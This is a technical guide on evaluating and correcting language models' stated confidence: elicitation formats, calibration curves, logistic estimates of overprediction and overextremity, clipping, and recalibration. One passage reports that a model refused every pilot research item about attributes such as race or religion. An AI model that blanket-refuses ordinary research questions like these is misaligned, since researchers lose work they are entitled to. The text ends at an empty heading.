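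The range of the scale also matters. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0–5 to 0–100 by how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to what the model's accuracy would allow. The 0–20 scale did best for every model, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2 (0.95 against 0.92). When the lowest permitted rating was 60, the models' ratings still clustered near 100, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69. This is a reason to be wary of 50–100% scales, although the bottom of the scale in these experiments meant "no confidence" rather than an even chance. The better discrimination of the 0–20 scale doesn't show that a or b would be closer to its ideal value, and a rating out of 20 is a probability only if the prompt defines it as one.

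Asking for a number may make a model express more certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model questions it should have been unsure about. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to choose a number, where 5 meant "certain". An evaluator who finds overconfidence with one reply format shouldn't assume it is equally large with another.

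### Asking for several answers

Another way to obtain low probabilities is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. If a model gives four different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least three are false. The lower-ranked guesses therefore fill in the low end of the curve, provided the evaluator keeps them. Usually, the evaluator scores only the top guess. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* found that probabilities from this version clustered on a few values about as much as those from a plain request for one answer. With the open model Qwen3-32B, the five most common values made up 92% of replies when it gave one answer and 93% when it gave two.

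The effect of asking for several guesses depends on how well calibrated the model already was. Xu and colleagues compared the two requests for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. In expert-level chemistry, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 50 points, asking for several guesses reduced it to between 24 and 37. In high-school biology, where the ECE was only 2 to 3 points, the same request raised it to between 7 and 9. Lowering confidence across the board would produce this pattern, since it helps an overconfident model and harms a well-calibrated one. The guesses' probabilities may also add up to more than 100%, which methods that normalise over alternatives correct.

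### Asking before or after the answer

A model can state a probability of success before or after it answers. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that these are different quantities. The first is the chance that the model will solve the problem, and the second is the chance that one particular answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a probability both before and after answering. In nearly all settings, the later probability was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The gains were mostly modest, and largest in mathematics, where working through a problem reveals how hard it is.

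Xu and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. In their ten-question test, the models estimated their score separately, without answering the questions. In expert-level chemistry, the ECE fell from about 50 points to between 16 and 22. In college biology, an easy subject for these models, it rose from 1 and 4 points to 17 for two of the three. But Kale changed when the model gave a probability for each question, whereas Xu and colleagues replaced those probabilities with an expected score. An expected score can't be used to fit a and b, because it doesn't show which questions the model thought it would get wrong.

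### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

When a model is asked for its confidence after an answer has been given, the confidence it states also depends on who appears to have given that answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They presented each option either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Both conditions used the same answers, three in four of which were wrong.

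The researchers measured confidence in three ways: as a stated percentage, as one of seven verbal levels from "very low" to "very high", and as the probability the model gave the token "true" when judging the answer. All three measures were higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Increase, average of six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
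| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal levels, converted to numbers | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is the average increase for verbal levels. Individual models varied widely, with stated percentages rising by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. Stated percentages also rose by an average of 10 points on mathematics problems, 8 points on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 16.5 points on MMLU questions without the options.

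Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", meaning that the model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. They note that flattering the user would have had the opposite effect. But the experimenters inserted all the answers, including many the model would never have chosen, so the test shows the effect of an answer's place in the conversation, not of having produced it. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, and the experiment can't show how much of the increase comes from that difference.

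Because the models judged all four options, this design also shows what their probabilities add up to, which own-answer confidence usually hides. Exactly one option is right, so calibrated probabilities would total 100% on average. Depending on the measure, the average totals were between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's. For the model's own answers, that is an average probability of 50 to 79% for hypotheses of which 25% are true. Overextremity alone can't push that average above 50%. With a = 0 and b between 0 and 1, hypotheses rated above 50% are true at least half of the time, and the others at least as often as stated. Since only 25% of the hypotheses are true, the average is highest, at 50%, when half of them are rated 100% and the rest 0%. The highest totals must therefore include overprediction of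 "this answer is correct".

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduces the overconfidence but, as the totals show, doesn't remove it. Xiong and colleagues had earlier tried a similar separation, asking for the answer in one chat session and its probability in another. An evaluator who wants to know what probabilities users see would keep the answer in the model's own turn. The problem mostly disappears with designated hypotheses, because the statement is already in the user's message.

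### Framing and multiple estimates

A designated hypothesis usually comes with some evidence, and the way the prompt introduces that evidence can change the reply. Jhang (*Hearsay or Fact?*, 2026) gave models an image caption and a hypothesis about the scene, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. Separate prompts added a sentence that human annotators had marked as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis, and introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings.

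With the first introduction, the new sentence moved the probability in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. With "Someone said that", the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the 15 configurations. Part of the reduction came from replies that moved the wrong way, whose share rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Changing the introduction between two tests could therefore look like a change in the model's calibration.

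Jhang also compared a single probability with the mean of five weighted estimates. With the mean, the share of results at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell in every configuration. The table gives four of these configurations, with the average movement in the expected direction.

| Model | Extreme results: one estimate → five | Movement: one estimate → five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% → 14.4% | 25.3 → 22.8 points |
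| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% → 17.5% | 22.0 → 22.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% → 4.3% | 18.6 → 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% → 4.9% | 20.0 → 6.3 points |

The fall in extreme results is partly arithmetic, since a weighted mean can reach 95% only if nearly all the weight is on very high estimates. The method also made the two small models respond much less to evidence. Fewer extreme results don't mean better calibration, which the test can't measure because it has no true outcomes from which to estimate a or b. A model that was already too cautious would become more so. Multiple estimates are best treated as a separate condition with its own calibration curve.

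### A recommended protocol

The evaluator should first designate the hypotheses, using a principle to decide which side of each question to call H. For example, H might be "the drug lowers the gene's activity". The evaluator then asks the model for the probability of H and, in a separate conversation, the probability of not-H, so that the model can't simply subtract its first reply from 100. The evaluator must record which wording produced each reply. Both wordings must go to the same model, because different models can give inconsistent probabilities. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes systems in which different models each gave a probability for one of three mutually exclusive outcomes, and the totals in its examples include 71% and 134%.

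Paired wordings separate a bias about the subject from a habit of agreeing. Fit one intercept to the replies about H and another to the replies about not-H, without converting the denials. If the slopes are equal, a bias about the subject gives the two intercepts opposite signs, as the previous section proved, while a habit of agreeing lowers both equally. So

subject part = (a for H − a for not-H)/2,

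agreement part = (a for H + a for not-H)/2.

If the intercepts are −0.8 for H and −0.2 for not-H, the subject part is −0.3 and the agreement part is −0.5, so agreement would account for most of the apparent overprediction of H.

The prompt should ask for a probability from 0 to 100% and define 0, 50 and 100. A prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0 and 100 clearly but describes 70 as "moderately confident", a vague label for a number that already has a meaning. The introduction to the evidence, the reply format and the number of estimates should stay the same throughout. Asking some questions twice shows how much a single reply can vary. In Jhang's study, repeated replies differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 for Qwen3-8B.

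The test also needs enough hypotheses that the evaluator expects to be false, including some that should get very low probabilities from the model. Adding the denials makes half of all the statements false, but if nearly every H is true, the converted probabilities will still cluster near the top of the scale. A short pilot shows whether the model's probabilities for H itself fall in both halves of the scale.

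Finally, the evaluator should count refusals and replies without a usable number, separately for each wording and outcome, because they are rarely random. In a pilot of Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, refused every item about attributes such as race or religion, and Jhang removed such items from the test. In Cacioli's test of seven small models, the confidence was unreadable for 18.8% of correct answers and 10.1% of wrong ones. At those rates, dropping the unreadable replies makes a model that is right 60% of the time appear to be right 57.5% of the time, which adds 2.5 points to its apparent overconfidence. Jhang's remedy is to repeat the analysis with each missing reply set to the value least favourable to the conclusion.

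## Drawing the calibration curve and estimating the two errors

After collecting the replies, an evaluator has a stated probability and an outcome for each hypothesis. The evaluator can then estimate the two errors in five steps: sort the replies into bins, plot the bins with their counts and margins of error, look at the shape, fit a and b by logistic regression, and check the fitted line against the bins. To illustrate these steps, suppose a model judges 400 statements and gives 100 of them a probability of 10%, 100 a probability of 30%, 100 a probability of 70%, and 100 a probability of 90%. In these four groups, 15, 29, 53 and 72 statements come true, respectively.

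### Choosing the bins

The invented model uses only four values, so each value can be its own bin, but most real replies need grouping. An appendix to *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) describes two common ways to group them. Equal-width bins divide the scale into equal stretches, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. The alternative, which most of the literature prefers, sets the edges so that the observed rates have similar margins of error, usually by putting about the same number of replies in each bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared the two in simulations based on image classifiers and found that equal-count bins generally gave a less biased expected calibration error (ECE).

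The ECE needs this care because chance alone makes it positive. On a test like the invented one, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 on average, since the 100 outcomes in each bin rarely match the stated rate exactly. With ten outcomes per bin, it would be about 0.09. The number of bins also affects the ECE, because more bins mean fewer replies in each. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (Vennos, Xing and Franck, 2026) cites rules of thumb that range from 10–20 bins to the square root of the number of replies.

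Equal-width and equal-count bins both work badly when replies bunch at a few values. In Dai and Wang's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 17 different values and stated exactly 100% in 68% of cases. Most equal-width bins would be nearly empty, and six of ten equal-count bins would contain only replies of 100%. A simpler method is to give each common value its own bin and merge rare values with their neighbours.

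Replies of exactly 0% and exactly 100% should each always have their own bin. The usual definition of bins, as in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), includes 100% in the top bin. Suppose that bin holds 100 replies of 90% and 100 replies of 100%, and that 95 of each come true. The average stated probability and the observed rate are both 95%, so the bin looks perfect, although the 90% replies are five points too low and the 100% replies are five points too high. *Calibrate* (2022) warns of this kind of cancellation within bins.

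Round numbers also tend to fall on the edges of bins. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the experiment on white blood cells, used five equal-width bins, and many replies were multiples of 5% or 10%. Hegeman and colleagues therefore computed each measure twice, with edge values in the upper bin and then in the lower bin, and averaged the results. Placing the edges between round numbers, for example at 12.5% and 22.5%, avoids the problem.

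### Plotting the curve

The plot should show each bin's point with the number of replies in the bin and an interval for the observed rate. *Calibrate* notes that without these, two curves can look identical even when their calibration errors are very different, because the replies are distributed differently over the bins.

| Stated probability | Replies | Came true | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
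| 10% | 100 | 15% | 9–23% |
| 30% | 100 | 29% | 21–39% |
| 70% | 100 | 53% | 43–62% |
| 90% | 100 | 72% | 63–80% |

The intervals here are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions and assume that outcomes are independent. If twenty of the statements concern the same drug, their outcomes will tend to agree, and the true margins of error will be wider.

The curve starts above the diagonal, meets it near 30%, and ends well below it. It is too flat, which suggests overextremity, and it crosses the diagonal below 50%, which suggests overprediction as well. The intervals at 70% and 90% exclude the stated probability, but the interval at 10% includes it, so the gap in that bin, taken alone, could be due to chance. Fitting a line uses all four bins together.

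### Fitting a and b

Logistic regression is a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The evaluator gives it the individual replies, not the bins, with the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) as the thing to predict and the stated log-odds L as the only predictor. For each reply, the equation gives a predicted rate

r = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bL)),

and the method finds the a and b that maximise

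Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)].

This sum is the logarithm of the probability of the observed outcomes, so the method picks the line under which those outcomes were most likely. Guthrie and Franck (2024) use the same fit in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, but write γ for the slope and ln δ for the intercept.

Two software settings can distort the estimates. The predictor has to be the log-odds of the stated probability. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses the stated confidence itself as the predictor in a logistic regression. That regression can correct the stated numbers, but its slope is not b, and a slope of 1 would not mean good calibration. Many programs also add a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero, which looks like overextremity. The effect is tiny with 400 replies but grows with fewer, so the evaluator should switch the penalty off.

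For the invented data, a is −0.39 with a standard error of 0.11, and b is 0.61 with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% intervals run from about −0.6 to −0.2 for a and from 0.46 to 0.75 for b, so the model has both errors. With this intercept, statements given 50% would come true about 40% of the time. At 90%, the stated log-odds are too high by 1.25. Overprediction accounts for 0.39 of this excess and overextremity for 0.86, or about 70%.

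The mean gap is 0.078 and the ECE is 0.10. None of these numbers shows what causes the errors. For instance, random error in the replies also flattens the line, through regression to the mean.

### The other intercept

Some studies estimate an intercept with the slope held at 1, which measures a different quantity. For the invented data, this gives −0.52 (standard error 0.13) instead of −0.39.

With b free, the intercept is the log-odds of the observed rate at a stated probability of 50%. With b held at 1, the intercept is the shift in log-odds that would make the average stated probability equal the outcome rate. This shift is zero exactly when the mean gap is zero, so it is effectively the mean gap on another scale and has the same weakness. The shift is +0.81 for Model A, which is purely overextreme and states 10% four times in five and 90% otherwise, even though the model does not underpredict.

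To separate the two errors, an evaluator should therefore report both b and the intercept from the fit with a free slope. The mean gap can also be reported as a summary of this particular test. The fixed-slope intercept, if reported, needs its own label because its usual name is ambiguous. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, a paper on medical statistics, calls the fixed-slope intercept "calibration in the large". *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses nearly the same name for the intercept it estimates jointly with the slope.

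### Checking the line against the bins

The equation predicts a rate for each bin, which the evaluator can compare with the observed rate. For the invented data, the predictions are 15.1, 28.8, 53.1 and 72.0%, and the observed rates are 15, 29, 53 and 72%. Real data would rarely fit so closely, since chance alone moves the rate in a bin of 100 by four or five points. With the slope held at 1, the equation can only shift the curve, and its predictions of 6, 20, 58 and 84% rise more steeply than the observed rates.

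Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, checked their fits by plotting predicted against observed rates. They also added squared and higher-order terms to see whether a curved line fit better.

Calibration can also be tested formally with the Pearson chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed counts, each divided by the variance expected by chance. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, explains that this statistic is unreliable when nearly every observation has its own value of the predictor. The bunching of language models' replies helps here, because many replies share each value. After comparing about 30 tests, Ebrahim still advises looking at the calibration plot, since formal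 tests often miss faults that it reveals.

A straight line in log-odds is the wrong shape when the error is confined to part of the scale. Suppose a model's stated probabilities of 10, 30 and 70% match the observed rates, but only 72% of the statements it puts at 90% come true. The fit gives a = −0.25 and b = 0.73, which indicates a moderate amount of each error, although the model has neither error at three of its four values. The line predicts a rate of 59% in the third bin, where the observed rate is 70%, and 80% in the fourth, where it is 72%. The chi-square statistic is 9.4 on two degrees of freedom, and a value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred tests if the line were right.

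The line also fails if the observed rate levels off near the top of the scale, if it falls and then rises again, or if the model uses one value with a special meaning, such as 50% for "I have no idea". The evaluator should then report the bins and describe the error where it occurs. Isotonic regression, which *Pinocchio* also uses, fits a curve that may take any shape as long as it never falls. It can correct the probabilities, but it gives no a or b, so it doesn't divide the error into two parts.

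### Replies of 0 and 100%

A stated probability of 100% has no finite log-odds, because calculating its odds (1 to 0) means dividing by zero. As a stated probability approaches 100%, its log-odds grow without limit, reaching 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 13.8 at 99.9999%. As it approaches 0%, its log-odds fall without limit in the same way. To include replies of 0% or 100% in the regression, the evaluator has to replace them with less extreme values, a step called clipping.

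The choice of value can change the result a lot. Suppose the invented model also gives a probability of 100% to another 100 statements, and 79 of them come true. Dai and Wang found the same rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at 100%.

| Treatment of the replies of 100% | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | −0.39 | 0.61 |
| Counted as 99% | −0.43 | 0.47 |
| Counted as 99.9% | −0.43 | 0.34 |
| Counted as 99.9999% | −0.40 | 0.16 |

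The replies and outcomes are the same in the last three rows, but the slope falls by two thirds. Moving the cut-off outwards puts these statements further to the right on the log-odds scale while their observed rate stays at 79%, so the line flattens to pass near them. It then fits the other bins badly. With a cut-off of 99.9%, the line predicts that 23% of the statements rated 10% will come true, but only 15% do.

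Published studies differ on where to clip probabilities. Budescu and Johnson replaced 0 and 100% with 1 and 99%, whereas *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), a study of event forecasting, clips only at 0.0001% and 99.9999%. The looser limits do little harm to forecasts with many decimal places, which rarely reach 0 or 100% exactly. But when a language model rounds to whole numbers, they turn its "100%" into 99.9999%, which is far more precise than a rounded answer can be.

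Errors in the answer key are another reason to clip. Paleka and colleagues show that when some outcomes are mislabelled, stating the true probability no longer earns a forecaster the best expected logarithmic score, because a few mislabelled outcomes with extreme forecasts can dominate the score. Logistic regression maximises this kind of score. If 2% of the labels are wrong, statements with a true probability of 99.9% will appear to come true only 97.9% of the time, and a perfectly calibrated model will look overextreme.

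Leaving out the replies of 0 and 100% also affects the fit. In the example, it removes the model's most overconfident statements. It is safest to report the observed rate at exactly 100% separately, followed by the fits with cut-offs of 99% and 99.9%. If the two slopes lead to different conclusions, the data do not determine b well enough to support either.

### Too few replies below 50%

The precision of b depends on how widely the stated probabilities are spread. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives a large-sample formula for its variance, which is equivalent to

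variance of b = 1/Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − L̄)²,

where wᵢ = rᵢ(1 − rᵢ) and L̄ is the average stated log-odds, weighted by w. If all the replies are close together, every Lᵢ is near L̄, the sum is small and the variance is large. The table applies the formula to 400 statements from a model with the same a and b as before, and changes only which probabilities it states.

| Stated probabilities | Standard error of a | Standard error of b |
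|---|---|---|
| 100 each at 10, 30, 70 and 90% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 360 at 90% and 40 at 10% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 200 each at 70 and 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 200 each at 90 and 95% | 0.81 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the 95% interval for b runs from about 0 to 1.2, so the data are compatible both with replies that carry no information and with replies that have no extremity error. The estimates of a and b are almost perfectly correlated, because a flatter line with a higher intercept fits the same two points nearly as well. This is the same problem that made Models A and B look identical at 90%.

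Including forty statements that the model rates at 10% improves the estimate of b more than moving half of the replies from 90% to 70%. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore look for statements to which the model assigns very low probabilities, rather than more with high probabilities.

### Testing for perfect calibration

In the invented data, a is 3.4 standard errors below 0 and b is 5.4 standard errors below 1. These comparisons test overprediction and overextremity separately. Vennos and colleagues test both at once with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of the outcomes under the fitted line with their probability under a = 0 and b = 1. If the model is calibrated and the sample is large, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. For the invented data this statistic is 40.7, a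 value that a calibrated model would reach about once in 700 million tests.

Guthrie and Franck instead calculate the probability that the forecasts are calibrated, given the outcomes. They assign equal prior probabilities to "calibrated" and "not calibrated" and use an approximation that penalises the fitted line for its two free parameters. For the invented data, this probability is below one in a million.

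The two approaches can disagree in closer cases. With 400 statements, Guthrie and Franck's method can give forecasts a 95% probability of being calibrated even though their likelihood-ratio statistic is 6.1, just above the 5.99 needed to reject calibration at the usual 5% level. A report should therefore include the method as well as the result. With thousands of statements, either method will detect errors too small to matter, so the sizes of a and b are more useful than the result.

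Guthrie and Franck use their probability of calibration for what they call boldness-recalibration, which is meant for forecasts that are well calibrated but too close to the outcome rate to be of much use. They measure boldness by the standard deviation of the predictions. The user sets a minimum probability of calibration, such as 95%, and the method searches for the intercept and slope that spread the predictions most without going below it. In their example, which uses predictions of home wins in the National Hockey League, lowering that minimum slightly widened the range of predictions from 26–78% to 10–91%.

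The wider predictions are useful for exploring what a bolder forecaster might have said, but the hockey games provide no new evidence for them. The method allows any extra spread that the data don't rule out, so it can allow a lot when the data set is small. Applying this adjustment before measuring overextremity would be a mistake.

### Several topics or judges at once

Fitting one line to the whole test can hide differences between its parts. Budescu and Johnson reanalysed two studies in which people stated their confidence before throwing a basketball from various distances. When they pooled all the throws, the calibration curve was clearly steeper than at any single distance. In the second study, once they allowed for distance and for differences between people, the slope was −0.07 and not significantly different from zero. People knew that longer shots were harder, but their confidence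 did not predict which shots from the same distance would go in. A language model could likewise get a fairly good slope merely by giving lower probabilities in harder subjects.

A multilevel model handles this by giving each person or topic its own intercept, and if necessary its own slope, while assuming that these vary around a common average. Estimates for groups with little data then rely more on data from the other groups. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* similarly gives a group with n outcomes a weighted average of its own a and b and the overall ones, with weight n/(n + 50) on its own. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits a shared slope to language-model forecasts on questions from nine sources and adjusts the intercept separately for each source. This lets overprediction differ between sources but assumes that overextremity is the same in all of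 them.

The cell-image experiment of November 2026 shows the full method. Each of its 300 novices first judged 100 cells and saw the true answer after each one. In a practice phase, they then saw a classifier's prediction after each judgment instead of the true answer. One group of 100 saw the classifier's original, overcautious probabilities, another saw probabilities corrected to match its 94% accuracy, and the last saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". All three groups then took a test without the classifier. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a multilevel logistic regression that gave each participant their own a and b and let both change between the first phase and the test.

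| What the classifier showed | b: start → test | a: start → test |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.13 → −0.03 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.08 → −0.01 |
| Labels only | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.07 → 0.02 |

Only the group that saw cautious probabilities became much less overextreme, with a 95% interval for b of 0.46 to 0.64 at the end. The proportion of correct yes-or-no judgments rose by three or four percentage points in all three groups, so the cautious display gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Hegeman and colleagues found no sign that participants had learned which cells they should be more certain about, and concluded that participants had mostly become less certain overall.

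At the start, the slope b varied widely between participants. Its standard deviation was 0.23 to 0.31, about as large as the average slope, so some novices' probabilities carried almost no information and others' were much better. Almost half of the early replies were at most 10% or at least 90%. The paper does not state how replies of exactly 0% and 100% were clipped, and the low slopes may partly depend on that choice.

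### More than two outcomes

Some questions have several possible outcomes, such as whether a gene's activity rises, falls or stays the same. Vennos and colleagues extend the equation by choosing one outcome as a baseline and comparing each of the others with it. If x is the stated probability and g the corrected one, then for each outcome j and baseline c,

ln(gⱼ/g_c) = aⱼ + bⱼ × ln(xⱼ/x_c).

With three outcomes there are two intercepts and two slopes, and perfect calibration means both intercepts are 0 and both slopes are 1. The results depend slightly on which outcome is the baseline. In one example, pictures that an image classifier labelled "plane" with 94% confidence were planes only about 80% of the time.

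Like the two-option format, this version requires each outcome to mean the same thing in every question. Options A to D on a multiple-choice test do not meet this requirement.

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, use a single slope for all the outcomes and move the neutral point from 50% to 1/C, where C is the number of outcomes:

ln((C − 1)p′/(1 − p′)) = b × ln((C − 1)p/(1 − p)).

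Here p′ is the corrected probability. With four outcomes, a probability of 25% stays the same and the others move towards or away from it. If b is 0.5, a stated 70% becomes 47%, whereas with two outcomes it would become 60%. If each outcome is corrected separately, the corrected probabilities need rescaling to add up to 100%. To avoid this, Han and Budescu worked with cumulative probabilities for economic forecasts, such as the chance that inflation would stay below each of a series of limits.

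### Correcting the probabilities

Once a and b are known, putting a new stated probability into the equation gives a corrected one. Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, and usually swap the letters, writing a for the slope and b for the intercept. Fitting it on log-odds has the advantage that already calibrated probabilities pass through unchanged (*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, 2026).

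Temperature scaling is a simpler correction that divides the log-odds by a temperature, T. It changes the slope to 1/T and leaves the intercept at zero, so it suits pure overextremity or underextremity. Correcting pure overprediction requires shifting the intercept and leaving the slope at 1. The invented model has both errors, and the table shows how each correction affects it.

| Correction | 10% becomes | 30% becomes | 70% becomes | 90% becomes | Mean gap | ECE |
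|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% | +0.078 | 0.103 |
| Slope only (T = 1.70) | 22% | 38% | 62% | 78% | +0.078 | 0.078 |
| Intercept only (−0.52) | 6% | 20% | 58% | 84% | 0 | 0.087 |
| Both (Platt scaling) | 15% | 29% | 53% | 72% | 0 | 0.001 |

Temperature scaling does not change the mean gap. The stated probabilities are symmetrical about 50%, so their average stays at 50% at any temperature, while 42% of the statements come true. Temperature scaling also makes the 10% and 30% replies less accurate. The shift removes the mean gap but moves those two replies further from the observed frequencies.

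The last row makes Platt scaling look better than it is, because the correction was fitted and evaluated on the same data. *Confidence scores for gated automation* avoids this by dividing the answers into ten parts and correcting each part with a line fitted to the other nine. Related questions have to stay in the same part. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* leaves out one forecast at a time, and states that its results may be optimistic because other forecasts on the same question can remain in the fitting data.

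Using a slope from someone else's test is riskier still. Forecasts by language models often seem too cautious. In an example from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), OpenAI's o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming record would survive another month, although it had estimated in its reasoning that the chance of a new record was about 0.13% a week, which implies more than 99%. A common remedy is to multiply the log-odds by a fixed factor above 1, which *AIA Forecaster* shows is Platt scaling without a shift. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a factor of √3, or about 1.73, that had suited earlier forecasts. On the paper's own forecasts, it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 (lower is better).

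Temperature scaling can also fail when the mean gap is large. Dividing log-odds never moves a probability across 50%, so no temperature can calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half of the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on school science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was at the limit of the range searched. Google's Gemma 3 1B was right on 25.5% of the science questions, and its ECE was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

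Shen proves that neither correction improves the ranking of the answers. Temperature scaling keeps their order at every temperature, and Platt scaling keeps it whenever the slope is positive. Gemma 3 12B was right on 89.2% of the science questions and had an ECE of only 0.051 after Platt scaling, so its corrected confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. But its AUROC was 0.509, which means that confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

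Isotonic regression reduced the ECE about as much as Platt scaling did, but on average it merged a model's 20 confidence levels into five. As a result, a user could no longer distinguish between some answers that the model had ranked differently.

The corrections did not carry over from one set of questions to the other. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on the questions about misconceptions.

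## Separating the model's error from the difficulty of the test

Shen's corrections worked on one set of questions and failed on another because a and b depend on the test as well as the model. A model can overpredict on one test and underpredict on another only because more of the second test's hypotheses are true. The slope similarly depends on how informative the evidence is. Separating the model's contribution from the test's requires an account of how a judge turns evidence into a probability.

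### One judge, several tests

Brenner and colleagues describe a case-based model of judgment in their 2012 paper. A purely case-based judge considers only the evidence about the case at hand, such as one company's sales and costs. The judge ignores how often the outcome occurs in similar cases and how well this kind of evidence predicts it.

Let C be the strength of the evidence for a hypothesis, positive when it points towards "true" and negative when it points towards "false". The judge states the log-odds

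L = kC,

where k is how strongly the judge reacts to evidence.

What the evidence is worth depends on the test. Suppose a share B of the hypotheses are true. Among the true ones, C follows a normal distribution with mean +dσ/2, and among the false ones a normal distribution with mean −dσ/2, both with standard deviation σ. The evidence is then centred at zero, and d is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. By Bayes' rule,

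log-odds of "true" given C = ln(B/(1 − B)) + ln[f(C | true)/f(C | false)],

where f is the density of C in each group. For two normal distributions with the same spread, the last term simplifies to (d/σ)C. Since C = L/k, the log-odds of the observed rate at a stated L are

ln(B/(1 − B)) + (d/(σk)) × L.

This is the calibration equation, with

a = ln(B/(1 − B)) and b = d/(σk).

The intercept depends only on the outcome rate. The slope compares the value of the evidence, d/σ, with the judge's reaction to it, k.

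The table shows the results for one judge, with k = 1.5 and σ = 1, on six tests. The slope is 1 when d = 1.5 and 0.67 when the evidence is weaker, at d = 1.

| Outcome rate B | a | True at "10%", d = 1.5 | True at "90%", d = 1.5 | True at "10%", d = 1 | True at "90%", d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 4.5% | 79.4% | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 90% | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| 70% | +0.85 | 20.6% | 95.5% | 35.0% | 91.0% |

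The judge is perfectly calibrated when half of the hypotheses are true and d is 1.5. The same judge overpredicts when true hypotheses are rarer and underpredicts when they are more common. With d = 1.5, the mean gap is about +12 points when 30% of hypotheses are true and −12 points when 70% are, although the judge reacts to any given piece of evidence in the same way. Weaker evidence makes the judge overextreme, and stronger evidence (d = 2, b = 1.33) makes it underextreme.

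Real judges may also lean towards one answer. If the judge adds a constant h to every reply, so that L = h + kC, the same steps give

a = ln(B/(1 − B)) − bh.

The evaluator knows B and can therefore calculate how much of the intercept comes from the outcome rate. In the previous section's invented data, 169 of 400 statements were true, or 42%, which is −0.31 in log-odds. The fitted intercept was −0.39. If half of the statements had been true, the intercept would have been about −0.08, and statements rated 50% would have come true 48% of the time. Most of that model's overprediction would disappear on a balanced test.

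A language model that judges each hypothesis in a separate conversation can't learn a test's outcome rate from the other questions. It has to rely on an expectation from its training, which may not match the test. Suppose that one in ten drugs affects a given gene, and that a model starts from this rate and weighs the evidence perfectly. On a test balanced so that half of the hypotheses are true, its intercept is +2.20, and the hypotheses it rates at 50% are true 90% of the time. An evaluator would find severe underprediction, even though the model's probabilities are right for drugs in general.

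### The stock-market experiments

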